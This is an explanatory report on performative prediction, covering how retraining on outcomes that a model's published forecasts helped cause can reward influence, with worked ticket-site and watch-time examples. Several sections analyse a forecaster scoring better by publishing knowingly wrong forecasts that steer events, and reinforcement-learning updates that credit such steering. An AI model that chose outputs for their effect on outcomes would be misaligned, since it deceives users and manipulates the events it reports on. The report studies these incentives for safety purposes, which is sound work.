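# Retraining on Outcomes That Predictions Helped Cause: When Training Rewards Influence

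## How does a prediction end up in the data that retrains the predictor?

Some predictions change the thing they predict. A poll can shift votes, and a public warning about a bank can lead its customers to withdraw their money. Computer scientists call such predictions *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that carries out an act, as saying "I apologise" does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) traces the worry about such predictions to work on economic forecasting in 1928.

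Machine learning adds a second effect to this old one. Companies that run a predictive model usually retrain it repeatedly on new data, and some of that data records events that the model's earlier predictions helped cause. The recorded answer to a training question is called a *label*, so the recorded outcome of an event that an earlier forecast influenced is an *influenced label*. The question is whether training on influenced labels only slightly distorts the model's picture of the world, or also rewards the model for influencing events.

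### One turn of the loop

A ticket site might use a model to estimate the chance that a concert will sell out, based on the artist, the venue and the sales so far. The site publishes the model's forecast, say 0.25, beside the listing. A high forecast leads fans to buy tonight instead of next week, and a low one leads them to put it off and forget. On the night of the show, the question resolves to 1 if the concert sold out and 0 if it did not. The time between the forecast and the resolution is the *resolution delay*.

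The site then scores the forecast. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. A forecast of 0.25 scores 0.0625 if seats remain and 0.5625 if the concert sells out.

Retraining uses scores to adjust a model's parameters, the many numbers in its formula that can be changed. A *gradient update* works out, for each parameter, how much the score would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly, then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the score. In the simplest case, the model's only parameter is the forecast itself. With a forecast p and an outcome y, the slope of the Brier score is 2(p − y). Suppose the forecast that a concert will sell out is 0.25, and each step is one hundredth of the slope. If any seats go unsold, the slope is 0.5 and the forecast falls to 0.245. If the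 concert sells out, the slope is −1.5 and the forecast rises to 0.265. When one concert in four sells out, three small steps down cancel one large step up, so the forecast stays at 0.25 on average. A model can therefore learn a probability from many yes-or-no outcomes.

Last, the site replaces the old model with the retrained one. The new model's forecasts go out to fans, and the loop starts over.

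Some live systems go from a user's action to an updated model in under an hour. Yandex Music, a streaming service, groups each user's listening events over a window of 15 minutes, passes them to a continuous training process and sends new parameters to the live service every 10 minutes. According to *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the median time from a listening event to an updated production model is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60. Such a system has to match the inputs the model had when it made a prediction with what the user did afterwards. In the recommender that *Monolith* (2022) documents, a component called the online joiner combines stored model inputs with the user's later actions to make a training example. After the system in *CS3* (2026) displays an item, it waits for a "label waiting period" before it sends the logs to training. A forecaster that trains on resolved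 questions about world events would go through the same steps over weeks or months instead of minutes.

### A promoted video and a crowded road

Short-video apps are a clear everyday example of predictions that fulfil themselves. Videos play automatically, so clicks reveal little about what people like, and the platforms rely on watch time, the number of seconds watched. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond a Scalar* that platforms log watch time for nearly every impression (one showing of one video to one person) and that predicted watch time directly affects which videos get exposure. In Hardt's model, average watch time is the sum of a stable part, such as the quality of the video, and a part proportional to the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. A high prediction therefore raises watch time, the platform logs the higher figure,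 and the next model is trained on it.

The effect can occur even if the video changes no one's tastes, because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, a tendency known as position bias. In a click log, an item that users disliked looks the same as one they never saw. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines a feedback loop as a mechanism that makes past rankings appear, in the data, to match users' preferences better than they did.

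*Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes this problem at the image-sharing site. Engineers trained a new ranking model on the latest engagement logs, using the same features as the live model, but it could not beat the live model. They then set aside a small share of traffic and showed those users a random sample of candidates in random order. Models trained on this small, lower-quality dataset outperformed models trained on the biased logs. This is good evidence that a deployed model shapes its successors' data and that accuracy suffers as a result, but it doesn't show that the model had acquired any tendency to influence users.

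Traffic forecasts can instead make themselves wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation service that recommends a small country road after a large event, because an accident has partly blocked the main road and the country road looks faster. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road jams and is no longer the fastest route.

In an extreme case, no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half leads to few cases, and any forecast of one half or below leads to many, so every possible forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this problem by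 giving two conditional forecasts, one with distancing and one without, because in the example the forecast affects case numbers only through the policy.

### Moved labels and credited outputs

Influence can enter training by two routes, one of which is through the labels. Suppose a ticket site publishes a 0.25 probability that a concert will sell out, the forecast prompts some fans to hurry, and the concert sells out. The outcome enters the training data as a label of 1. A gradient update that treats this label as fixed pulls the forecast towards 1 exactly as hard as it would have if a good review had caused the sellout, because the update doesn't depend on what caused the label.

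Under a different training procedure, the site could publish several forecasts for similar concerts, wait for the outcomes, and adjust the model to make the best-scoring forecasts more likely in future. Low forecasts make some fans complacent, and those fans leave seats empty, which gives the low forecasts good scores. The procedure then makes low forecasts more likely, so it rewards the model partly for changing the outcome.

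Whether training rewards influence depends on this difference. A label that a prediction has changed can mislead a model, and this did some harm at Pinterest. But *steering*, which means choosing outputs for their effect on events instead of their accuracy, requires some way for an output to get credit for its effect.

### What scoring rules assume

The Brier score belongs to a family called *proper scoring rules*, which statisticians designed to make honesty the best policy. Let q be the true probability of an event and p the published forecast. The expected Brier score is

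(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand part measures inaccuracy and is zero when p equals q. The right-hand part measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest at q = 0.5 and zero when the event is certain or impossible. If q is fixed, the forecaster cannot change the right-hand part and does best by reporting q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

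All of this depends on q staying fixed. Boeken and colleagues note that most of the literature takes this for granted. They also note that a 1956 paper by John McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

Without the assumption, q depends on p. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write this dependence as a function f in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. For a yes-or-no event, f(p) is the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public and people have acted on it. We can call f the *outcome response* and its slope, b, the *influence slope*, which is the change in the event's true probability per unit change in the forecast. In the classical case, the slope is zero. A positive slope means that a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as with watch time,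 and a negative slope means that it makes the event less likely, as with traffic.

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is accurate after its own effect on the event is counted, so f(p) = p. A *score-optimal forecast* is the forecast with the best expected score after that effect is counted. The two are equal when f has zero slope.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field when it first appeared in 2020, defines a counterpart of the pair for whole models. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss on a fixed body of data, whereas here the data depend on which model is deployed. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it induces, so that retraining would return it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it induces. Perdomo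 and colleagues prove that repeatedly fitting a new model to the data the last one produced converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped) and the data change little enough in response to the model. Without those conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

Stability is much easier to verify than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a developer can use a single model's own data to check whether it is stable, whereas claiming it is optimal involves comparing it with every model the developer might have deployed.

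### A forecast that scores best by being wrong

Let the ticket site's outcome response be

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p.

If the site forecasts no chance of a sell-out, the true chance is 20%. If it forecasts certainty, fans rush to buy and the true chance is 40%. Each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true chance by two percentage points, so the influence slope is 0.2. The 20% baseline and the 0.2 slope are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of a real site. They make the example a special case of a biased-coin problem that Perdomo and colleagues use to distinguish stability from optimality, and their formulas give the same two forecasts. The scores below were calculated for this report from the formula for f.

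The fixed point solves p = 0.2 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.25. The site predicts 25%, fans react, and 25% of such concerts sell out. Inaccuracy is zero, and the expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

The score-optimal forecast minimizes the expected score with f(p) in place of q. That score simplifies to 0.2 − 0.2p + 0.6p², which is lowest at p = 1/6, or about 0.167.

| Published forecast | True probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
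|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2000 |
| 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.0400 | 0.2100 | 0.2500 |

A forecaster who wants the best score should therefore announce a one-in-six chance of a sell-out, although the true chance after the announcement is about 23%. The inaccuracy worsens the score by 0.0044, but the low forecast also keeps some buyers at home, which makes a sell-out rarer and easier to predict and improves the score by 0.0086. The net gain is about 0.0042, or roughly 2% of the score at the fixed point. This gain is small, but it rewards a forecast that the forecaster could know to be wrong.

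Near the fixed point, lowering the forecast from 0.25 to 0.24 lowers the true probability to 0.248. The forecast is now off by 0.008, which adds 0.000064 to the expected squared error. But the event has also become more predictable, which reduces the expected squared error by about 0.001, some fifteen times as much. The gain is larger because the penalty for a small forecast error grows with the square of the error, while the reduction from a small change in the event's probability is proportional to the change.

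Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explain the same thing with a betting market. A trader has bought shares in an outcome at every price up to the fair one. If buying a few more would itself make the outcome more likely, the trader may gain overall by buying them at a small loss, because the shares already held become more valuable.

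Scoring does not reward a forecast for fulfilling itself. The self-fulfilling forecast is the fixed point, and in these examples another forecast scores better unless the fixed point is exactly 0.5. The best forecast can be above or below the fixed point. In the mirror-image case, f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p, the fixed point is 0.75 and the best forecast is 0.833, an exaggeration that makes a likely event likelier. With the same slope and a fixed point of 0.5, the best forecast is also 0.5, so there is no distortion. In a self-defeating case, f(p) = 0.3 − 0.2p, the fixed point is again 0.25 but the best forecast is about 0.286. The forecaster gains by overstating the risk because the warning lowers the true probability, to about 0.243. In each distorted case, the score improves because the event becomes closer to certain or to impossible.

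Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast of a bank run affects whether readers withdraw their money. The outcome response has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so if the newspaper publishes any of these probabilities, the run happens with that probability. All three forecasts are therefore accurate, but their expected Brier scores differ. The score is 0.09 at 0.1 and at 0.9, and 0.24 at 0.6, where lower is better. A forecaster trained on this score would do equally well whether the bank is very likely to survive or very likely to fail, and worse when the outcome is uncertain. The two extremes tie because the Brier score is symmetric. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld show that an asymmetric scoring rule can favour one particular outcome even if it is strictly proper.

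The ticket site's problem arises in many other cases. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an outcome response, gentle enough to have only that fixed point, under which some other forecast scores better. They also prove that if the outcome response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is a fixed point with probability zero, excluding forecasts of 0 or 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reaches a compatible result in a separate model, where proper scoring rules can give an expert reason to manipulate the world with predictions.

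All of these results concern a forecaster who takes all of f into account when choosing p. A forecaster could instead treat the event's probability as given, report it, and report again each time it shifts. In the ticket example, this forecaster will end at the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues show in their supplement that the gradient of the expected score is the sum of an accuracy term and an influence term. A training procedure need not compute both, so it could resemble either forecaster.

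## Does ordinary supervised retraining reward a prediction for moving its outcome?

The ticket site's updates in the first example were a simple case of *supervised retraining*, which fits a model to recorded pairs of questions and outcomes. People who have thought about it disagree about which of the two forecasters it produces.

The site publishes a forecast, fans act on it, and the site then computes gradients from whether the forecast came true. Some forecasts come true because people read them, so one view is that training on the results should encourage self-fulfilling prophecies. The opposite view is that it doesn't, because the gradient calculation treats the outcome as a fixed 0 or 1 and leaves out any effect the forecast had on it.

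John_Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden debated the two views in 2019, using the Predict-O-Matic, a question-answering machine in a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would treat itself as one more object in its data and would not, by default, search for predictions that make themselves true. Finnveden objected in the comments that training would favour a model that could foresee its own effects, because its predictions would come true. John_Maxwell answered that stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model in small steps using samples of data, only adjusts parameters to fit the recorded situations and outcomes. Finnveden agreed that this method calculates its gradient as if the data stayed constant, but he still expected an algorithm that tried things until something worked to end up looking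 for fixed points. It turned out that John_Maxwell meant supervised learning, while Finnveden meant something closer to *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model according to the rewards that follow its outputs.

The disagreement is about which derivative a procedure computes, and a few lines of calculus can answer that for the Brier score.

### Two parts of one gradient

When the site publishes a forecast p, the concert sells out with probability f(p), and the forecast then scores (1 − p)². Otherwise the forecast scores p². The expected Brier score is therefore

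f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p².

Changing p affects this in two ways. It changes the score that goes with each outcome, and it changes how often each outcome occurs. The derivative has a part for each:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p),

where f′(p) is the influence slope. The first part is the *accuracy term*, which moves the forecast towards the true probability. The second is the *influence term*. It multiplies the influence slope by 1 − 2p, which is how much worse the forecast scores if the concert sells out than if it doesn't.

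At the ticket site's fixed point of 0.25, the accuracy term is zero. The forecast scores 0.5 worse if the concert sells out than if it doesn't, and multiplying that by the slope of 0.2 gives an influence term of 0.1. The full derivative is positive, so a site that followed it would lower its forecast, and fewer concerts would sell out.

The table below gives both terms at four forecasts. The values, like the other worked numbers in this section, are this report's own calculations from assumed response functions. Positive values push the forecast down, and negative values push it up.

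| Published forecast | Accuracy term | Influence term | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.400 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.167 | −0.133 | 0.133 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

The two terms cancel at one-sixth, the score-optimal forecast.

Supervised retraining uses the slope from the first example, 2(p − y), which holds the recorded outcome y constant. Averaged over many concerts, that slope is 2(p − f(p)), which is the accuracy term without the influence term. At a forecast of 0.25, the average is zero, so retraining leaves the forecast there even though the influence term is 0.1.

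Treutlein and Hudson, in a follow-up to their work with Oesterheld on scoring rules, trace the difference to the order of averaging and differentiating. Averaging the score over outcomes before differentiating produces both terms, because the probabilities of the outcomes vary with the forecast. If you instead differentiate the score of each recorded outcome and then average, only the accuracy term appears. They describe the second procedure with a *stop-gradient*, a machine-learning software instruction that passes a number through unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. For a broad class of proper scoring rules, they show that the resulting gradient is (f(p) − p) times a factor that depends only on the rule and the forecast, so the gradient is zero at every fixed point.

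The ticket site doesn't need to add a stop-gradient to its code, because training software computes derivatives only through the arithmetic that produced the loss. The forecast affected the sell-out through people's decisions about whether to buy tickets, which are not part of that arithmetic, and the log records only the result. In a large neural network, the chain rule multiplies the loss's slope with respect to the forecast by each parameter's effect on the forecast, so a term missing from that slope is missing for every parameter.

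Supervised retraining also leaves out the influence term under the logarithmic score, which language models usually train on, even though the term is larger there. At a forecast of 0.25, it is about 0.22, compared with 0.1 for the Brier score.

Engineers could put the term back by training through a differentiable simulation of the fans, or by estimating from data how outcomes respond to the model. Treutlein and Hudson point out that some work on performative prediction estimates the full gradient, and that *policy gradients*, a family of reinforcement-learning updates, would also optimise for the forecast's effect.

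### What influenced labels still do

Even without the influence term, the training data still depend on the forecasts the site published. Suppose the site publishes 0.5 for a whole season of similar concerts and 30% of them sell out. A new model fitted to those results forecasts 0.30. If the site publishes that forecast and refits the model after each season, 26% of concerts sell out in the next season and 25.2% in the one after. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure *repeated risk minimisation*. In this example, each round reduces the distance to the fixed point of 0.25 to a fifth of what it was.

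This gives the first view some support. Supervised retraining does lead to a self-fulfilling forecast, since 0.25 is accurate only because the site publishes it. But its score isn't why the model settles there. If the site starts from one-sixth, which has the best expected score once the forecast's effect on the outcome is counted, the next two forecasts are 0.233 and 0.247, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.1833 towards 0.1875. A procedure that rewarded influence would stay at one-sixth.

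In the 2019 comments, Demski imagined a person who often does what the machine predicts. The predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, the machine learns that behaviour, and the pair can end up at a fixed point even though the learning algorithm never searches for one.

Hardt gives a general formula for this kind of drift. In his watch-time model, let s be the stable part of the outcome, m the current prediction, and β the *feedback coefficient* that multiplies the prediction. Refitting then gives

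next m = s + βm.

If β is between −1 and 1, repeated refitting settles at s/(1 − β). For the ticket site, s and β are both 0.2, which gives 0.25. Positive feedback amplifies s, doubling it when β is 0.5 and multiplying it by ten when β is 0.9. When β is 1, no stable prediction exists, because each refit adds s to the previous prediction.

Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is *regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the rule becomes

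next m = (s + βm)/(1 + δ),

and it converges if and only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, apart from a model that starts at the fixed point. The new fixed point is s/(1 + δ − β). Suppose β is 3, so that without a penalty predictions roughly triple each round. A penalty of 6 makes them settle at a quarter of s. These predictions are badly wrong as numbers, since the actual watch time would be 1.75 times s, but they still rank the videos correctly by their stable part. If the feedback coefficient is known, the unpenalised fixed point can be recovered by rescaling, provided one exists.

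Hardt concludes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality. That depends on the feedback being the same for every item. He also works out the unequal case, where the prediction for each item settles at s/(1 − β), with s the item's stable watch time and β its feedback coefficient, and there the ranking can change. A video with a stable watch time of 10 seconds and a coefficient of 0.2 settles at 12.5 seconds, while one with 8 seconds and 0.5 settles at 16, so the second overtakes the first because it gains more from promotion. A platform that ranks by these predictions will favour videos that gain more from promotion. An outside observer could easily mistake this for steering, even though no update rewarded the model for promoting anything.

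The formula also gives a way to measure the feedback, because the ratio of each change in the model to the previous one equals β when there is no penalty. The ticket site's forecast fell by 0.20 and then by 0.04, a ratio of 0.2. Three successive models are enough, even before the process converges. But the method assumes that nothing else changed between rounds. Hardt notes that this assumption fails if the stable part or the feedback varies over time.

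Whether retraining settles also depends on how far the model moves at each update. Treutlein and Hudson show that, under mild conditions on the scoring rule, small gradient steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the influence slope there is below 1, however negative it is. Full refitting also needs the slope to be above −1, so a strongly self-defeating forecast can keep it from settling. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam with probability p, and the true chance is 0.9 − 1.5p, or zero if that is negative. The fixed point is 0.36. Starting from 0.4, full refitting gives 0.30, 0.45, 0.225 and 0.56, and ends up alternating between 0 and 0.9. If each update instead moves the forecast a fifth of the way to the current true chance, the forecasts are 0.38, 0.37 and 0.365, approaching the fixed point.

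### Why several fixed points don't bring a preference

Some events, like the bank run in the newspaper example, have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. If some of these forecasts score better because they make the world more predictable, training might favour the best-scoring one. Even a predictor with no goals of its own would then start steering towards more predictable futures.

A researcher proposed this argument on the same forum and later withdrew it because retraining does not favor the outcome that is easier to predict. Suppose a model gives self-fulfilling prediction A 70% and self-fulfilling prediction B 30%. It issues A 70% of the time, so A happens 70% of the time, and the training data have the same 70–30 split as the model's predictions. Even if B is easier to predict in detail, training makes the model slightly better at predicting the details of A and good at predicting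 those of B, but doesn't change the split apart from random drift. Similarly, in Hardt's analysis of language models trained on text from earlier models, a model trained only on the previous model's text is on average the same as that model.

The ticket site can show this for a published probability. Suppose that for one kind of concert the outcome response is

- 0.06 + 0.4p for forecasts up to 0.2,
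- 1.6p − 0.18 for forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4,
- 0.3 + 0.4p for forecasts above 0.4.

The forecasts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are all fixed points. Retraining returns to 0.1 or 0.5 after a small disturbance but moves away from 0.3, where the influence slope is 1.6. The forecast 0.1 scores much better than 0.5, with an expected Brier score of 0.09 compared with 0.25.

If the site starts at 0.35, refitting gives 0.38, 0.428 and 0.471, approaching 0.5, and the expected score worsens from 0.2365 to 0.25. If the site starts at 0.25, refitting gives 0.22, 0.172 and 0.129, approaching 0.1. The starting point determines which fixed point the model reaches, because the accuracy term is zero at both and doesn't compare them. The full derivative at 0.35 is 0.42, so following it instead lowers the forecast past the fixed point at 0.1 to 0, where the true chance is 6% and the expected score is 0.06.

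Two complications qualify the conclusion. Vanessa Kosoy described the first in the 2019 comments. In her example, a machine announces one outcome, sampled from its own probabilities. Outcome A happens 99% of the time when the machine announces it, while B always happens when announced. A learner that assumes the outcomes have a fixed frequency ends up always announcing B, which looks like a preference for the prediction that more reliably comes true.

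The accuracy term alone explains it. If the machine announces A 70% of the time, A happens 69.3% of the time, so refitting lowers the share of A slightly. The share halves about every 69 refits. If announcements of B also failed, say 0.5% of the time, the share of A would settle at one third instead of zero. Each failed announcement adds a label for the other outcome, and the split settles where both kinds of failure happen equally often. Retraining does gradually shift the model towards prophecies that fulfil themselves reliably, but it would not make the model try to improve their reliability.

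The second complication is noise. In the example with three fixed points, suppose the site updates after every concert, with steps of one hundredth of the slope. The forecast then fluctuates around its fixed point with a standard deviation of roughly 0.065 near 0.5 and 0.04 near 0.1, because outcomes near 0.5 are less predictable. Both points are 0.2 from the dividing line at 0.3, so the forecast will cross that line more readily from the high side. In the long run it will spend more time near 0.1, the forecast with the better score.

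This is a weak version of the random-change algorithm that Finnveden described, in which settings that score badly keep changing, so those that score well persist. Averaging each update over a hundred concerts would cut the wandering to a tenth and make crossings very rare. Shrinking the steps over time would also make them very rare. The effect therefore depends on how noisy the updates are, and it should be small with large training batches.

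### Training only on forecasts that nobody saw

A developer can also stop forecasts from influencing labels. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argued that preventing self-confirming predictions requires labels that the model's output did not influence. The design Dai explained randomly selects questions for training and keeps the model's answers to them sealed until the labels exist. Because the model can't tell in advance which questions will be selected, it can't behave differently on them.

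The ticket site could do this by hiding its forecast for one concert in ten and training only on those concerts. Suppose 22% of concerts sell out when no forecast appears, so the model learns to predict 0.22. When the site publishes that number for the other concerts, 24.4% of them sell out. The training labels are now free of the forecasts' influence, but the published forecasts are about two points too low because the model learned only from concerts with hidden forecasts. With ordinary retraining, the forecasts become accurate for the people who read them, but the labels carry the effect of earlier forecasts.

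In the comments under Dai's post, Dai and Evan Hubinger also discussed whether a model might give up accuracy now to make later questions easier. Dai reasoned that online gradient descent works against this, because the gradient for the current question pushes away from parameters that do worse on it to help with future ones. Hubinger replied that a model with such long-range aims might still arise if such models are simpler or easier for training to find. That would be an accident of how models generalise, since the updates themselves would not reward it.

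### Training that ignores consequences by design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design requirement that training not reward a prediction for moving its outcome. The paper proposes a system whose central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability of statements given a fixed dataset. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. The paper gives requirements and proofs for this system but no trained model.

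The requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*. Informally, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of publishing something. Bengio and colleagues use the requirement to support a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

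They also define consequence invariance formally, using symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after deployment. Swapping heads and tails throughout the future leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling affects it, meaning that a step from one Predictor to another is as probable as the step between their relabelled counterparts. A reward for heads would break this symmetry.

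The two-term gradient shows how the definitions may differ. The influence term of the Brier score favours certainty, pushing an event towards whichever outcome is already more likely, whether heads or tails. Suppose an event's probability equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between one quarter and three quarters, as in one of the paper's examples. The accuracy term is then zero in that range, and the influence term pushes forecasts below one half down and forecasts above it up, with equal strength at equal distances from one half. Swapping the outcomes turns each push into its mirror image, so a procedure that followed the full derivative would pass this symmetry test while breaking the plain requirement. The paper acknowledges that its invariance doesn't protect against targets that the symmetry leaves in place, and it leaves the exact relationship between the two requirements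 to future work.

Under the plain requirement, the consequences of deploying a Predictor must not feed back into the same training run. But people who later observe those consequences may add them as ordinary records to an enlarged dataset for a later run. This could let influence back into training, and the derivation shows how much returns.

The later run treats each record as a fixed fact, so its gradient contains only accuracy terms, as in the ticket site's updates, and the influence term does not return. But the training data still includes the influenced labels. If the site keeps all its old concerts and adds an equal number each season, starting from a published forecast of 0.5, successive models forecast 0.30, 0.28 and 0.272. They approach 0.25 more slowly than before because old records dilute new ones, but they converge to the same value. Consequence-invariant training therefore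 doesn't keep a Predictor's effects out of its successors' data.

The allowance also relies on a boundary between runs, which is clear for a model that engineers retrain once a year but hard to find in a service that trains continuously, like Yandex Music. The derivation gives a test that doesn't need the boundary. If every update differentiates the loss with the recorded outcome held constant, the influence term is absent, however recent the outcome is. If some update credits an output for the outcome, waiting for the next run doesn't remove that credit. The same is true of choosing between saved versions of a model by their error after deployment, which Bengio and colleagues also prohibit.

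Their design can make better use of these records than simple refitting does, because it requires the Predictor to answer questions of the form "what is the probability of this event if the system publishes q?" If the ticket site's records include the forecast beside each outcome, a model can learn from two seasons that publishing 0.5 led to 30% and publishing 0.3 led to 26%. Assuming a linear response, it can work out the outcome for any forecast. The Scaffold can then publish 0.25 straight away, the forecast that remains correct once people have read it.

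A Predictor that has learned the outcome response has the information needed to steer outcomes, but its training gives it no incentive to use that information to choose one. In the case with three fixed points, forecasts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would all be accurate, so the Scaffold has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues want it to choose by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the safer option. If its rule were to pick the forecast with the best expected score, it would publish 0.1 and keep most of these concerts from selling out.

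## How can a reinforcement-learning update credit a forecast with its own effect?

Supervised retraining leaves out the influence term because the software can't differentiate through people's decisions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that derivative, because it varies the model's output, records the reward that follows each output, and makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. If people saw an output and acted on it before the event resolved, the reward reflects the output's effect on them.

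The basic version of the reinforcement-learning update is the *score-function update*, or REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. "Score" here is the statistical term for the derivative of a log-probability and is unrelated to the Brier score. The worked numbers in this section are this report's own calculations from assumed responses.

### Deriving the update

Suppose the ticket site stops computing a single forecast for each concert and draws one at random from a distribution that the model controls. Let π(x) be the probability that the model draws the forecast x. Let R(x) be the average reward after the site publishes x, where the reward is the Brier score with its sign flipped, so that higher is better. The expected reward is

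J = Σ π(x) R(x),

summed over all possible forecasts. Training adjusts a parameter θ, which changes how often each forecast comes up. It doesn't change what fans do once they have seen a particular forecast, so R(x) stays constant and

dJ/dθ = Σ R(x) · dπ(x)/dθ.

The site can't compute this sum directly, because it only sees rewards for forecasts that it published. A piece of algebra known as the log-derivative trick solves the problem. The derivative of log π(x) is dπ(x)/dθ divided by π(x), so

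dJ/dθ = Σ π(x) · R(x) · d log π(x)/dθ.

This is an average over the forecasts the model draws, so a single published forecast x with reward r gives an estimate, r · d log π(x)/dθ, that is correct on average. The site draws a forecast x, publishes it, waits for the reward, and moves θ in the direction that makes x more likely, in proportion to r.

To compute the estimate, the site needs the reward r, which it observes, and the model's own probability for the forecast, which the software can differentiate because the model computed it. The fans' reaction affects the estimate only through r, so the site doesn't need to know the outcome response f or its slope.

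In practice the site would subtract a *baseline*, such as the average reward, so that better-than-average forecasts become more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. This reduces noise without changing the average update. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* that the average stays the same because probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the average of d log π(x)/dθ zero.

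Both gradient terms appear if the site draws its forecasts from a bell curve with mean μ. Each forecast is then μ plus a random deviation that doesn't depend on μ, so raising μ slightly raises every forecast by the same amount. The derivative of J with respect to μ is therefore the average slope of R. Since −R(x) is the expected Brier score from the previous section, the expected update is minus the average, over the sampled forecasts, of

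2(x − f(x)) + f′(x)(1 − 2x).

These are the accuracy term and the influence term, although nobody has modelled how fans respond.

### The ticket site with sampled forecasts

In this example, the bell curve has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the outcome response is still 0.2 + 0.2p. The derivative d log π(x)/dμ is (x − μ) divided by the squared standard deviation, which is −20 for a forecast of 0.20 and +20 for a forecast of 0.30. The average reward is −0.189. The table shows one forecast on each side of the mean, and a negative push lowers the mean.

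| Published forecast | Result | Chance of result | Reward | Reward minus average | Push on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | seats left | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.149 | −2.98 |
| 0.20 | sold out | 0.24 | −0.64 | −0.451 | 9.02 |
| 0.30 | seats left | 0.74 | −0.09 | 0.099 | 1.98 |
| 0.30 | sold out | 0.26 | −0.49 | −0.301 | −6.02 |

Weighted by the chance of each result, the push is −0.1 after either forecast. That matches the full derivative at 0.25.

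If fans ignored the listings and 25% of concerts sold out after either forecast, the average push would be 0.02 after a forecast of 0.20 and −0.02 after a forecast of 0.30, and the two would cancel. The downward push therefore comes entirely from the one concert in a hundred that fails to sell out because the site forecast 0.20, and the one in a hundred that sells out because it forecast 0.30. The pushes from individual concerts are up to ninety times as large as their average, so the site would need many concerts to detect the direction.

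If the site follows the average push with a step size of one tenth, its mean forecast goes from 0.25 to 0.24 to 0.231, and each update closes 12% of the remaining distance to one-sixth. At one-sixth, forecasts slightly above and slightly below the mean earn the same reward, so the average push is zero. The mean settles at exactly one-sixth only because the expected score here is a quadratic curve. With another scoring rule or response, sampling over a wide range would slightly shift where it settles.

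A simpler method gives nearly the same result. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the estimates in a *Q-function*, which stores an estimated reward for each possible output, would converge to the scores that forecasts earn after people react to them. If the ticket site tried forecasts of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 many times each and kept a running average of each one's score, 0.15 would have the best average, and the site would publish it.

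### The same reward on an outcome that was already fixed

The influence term appears only when a sampled forecast can affect the outcome it is scored against. Suppose the site takes last year's concerts from its archive, draws new forecasts for them, and scores each against the recorded result. The reward formula is the same, but a forecast drawn today cannot change how many tickets people bought last year. The true probability in the derivation is then a constant q, so its slope is zero and the expected update contains only 2(μ − q). If the site published 0.25 for those concerts, a quarter of them sold out, and the mean stays at 0.25. Reinforcement learning on an archive of resolved questions thus behaves like supervised retraining. Published forecasts may still have influenced the archived outcomes, but no newly sampled forecast gets credit for that influence.

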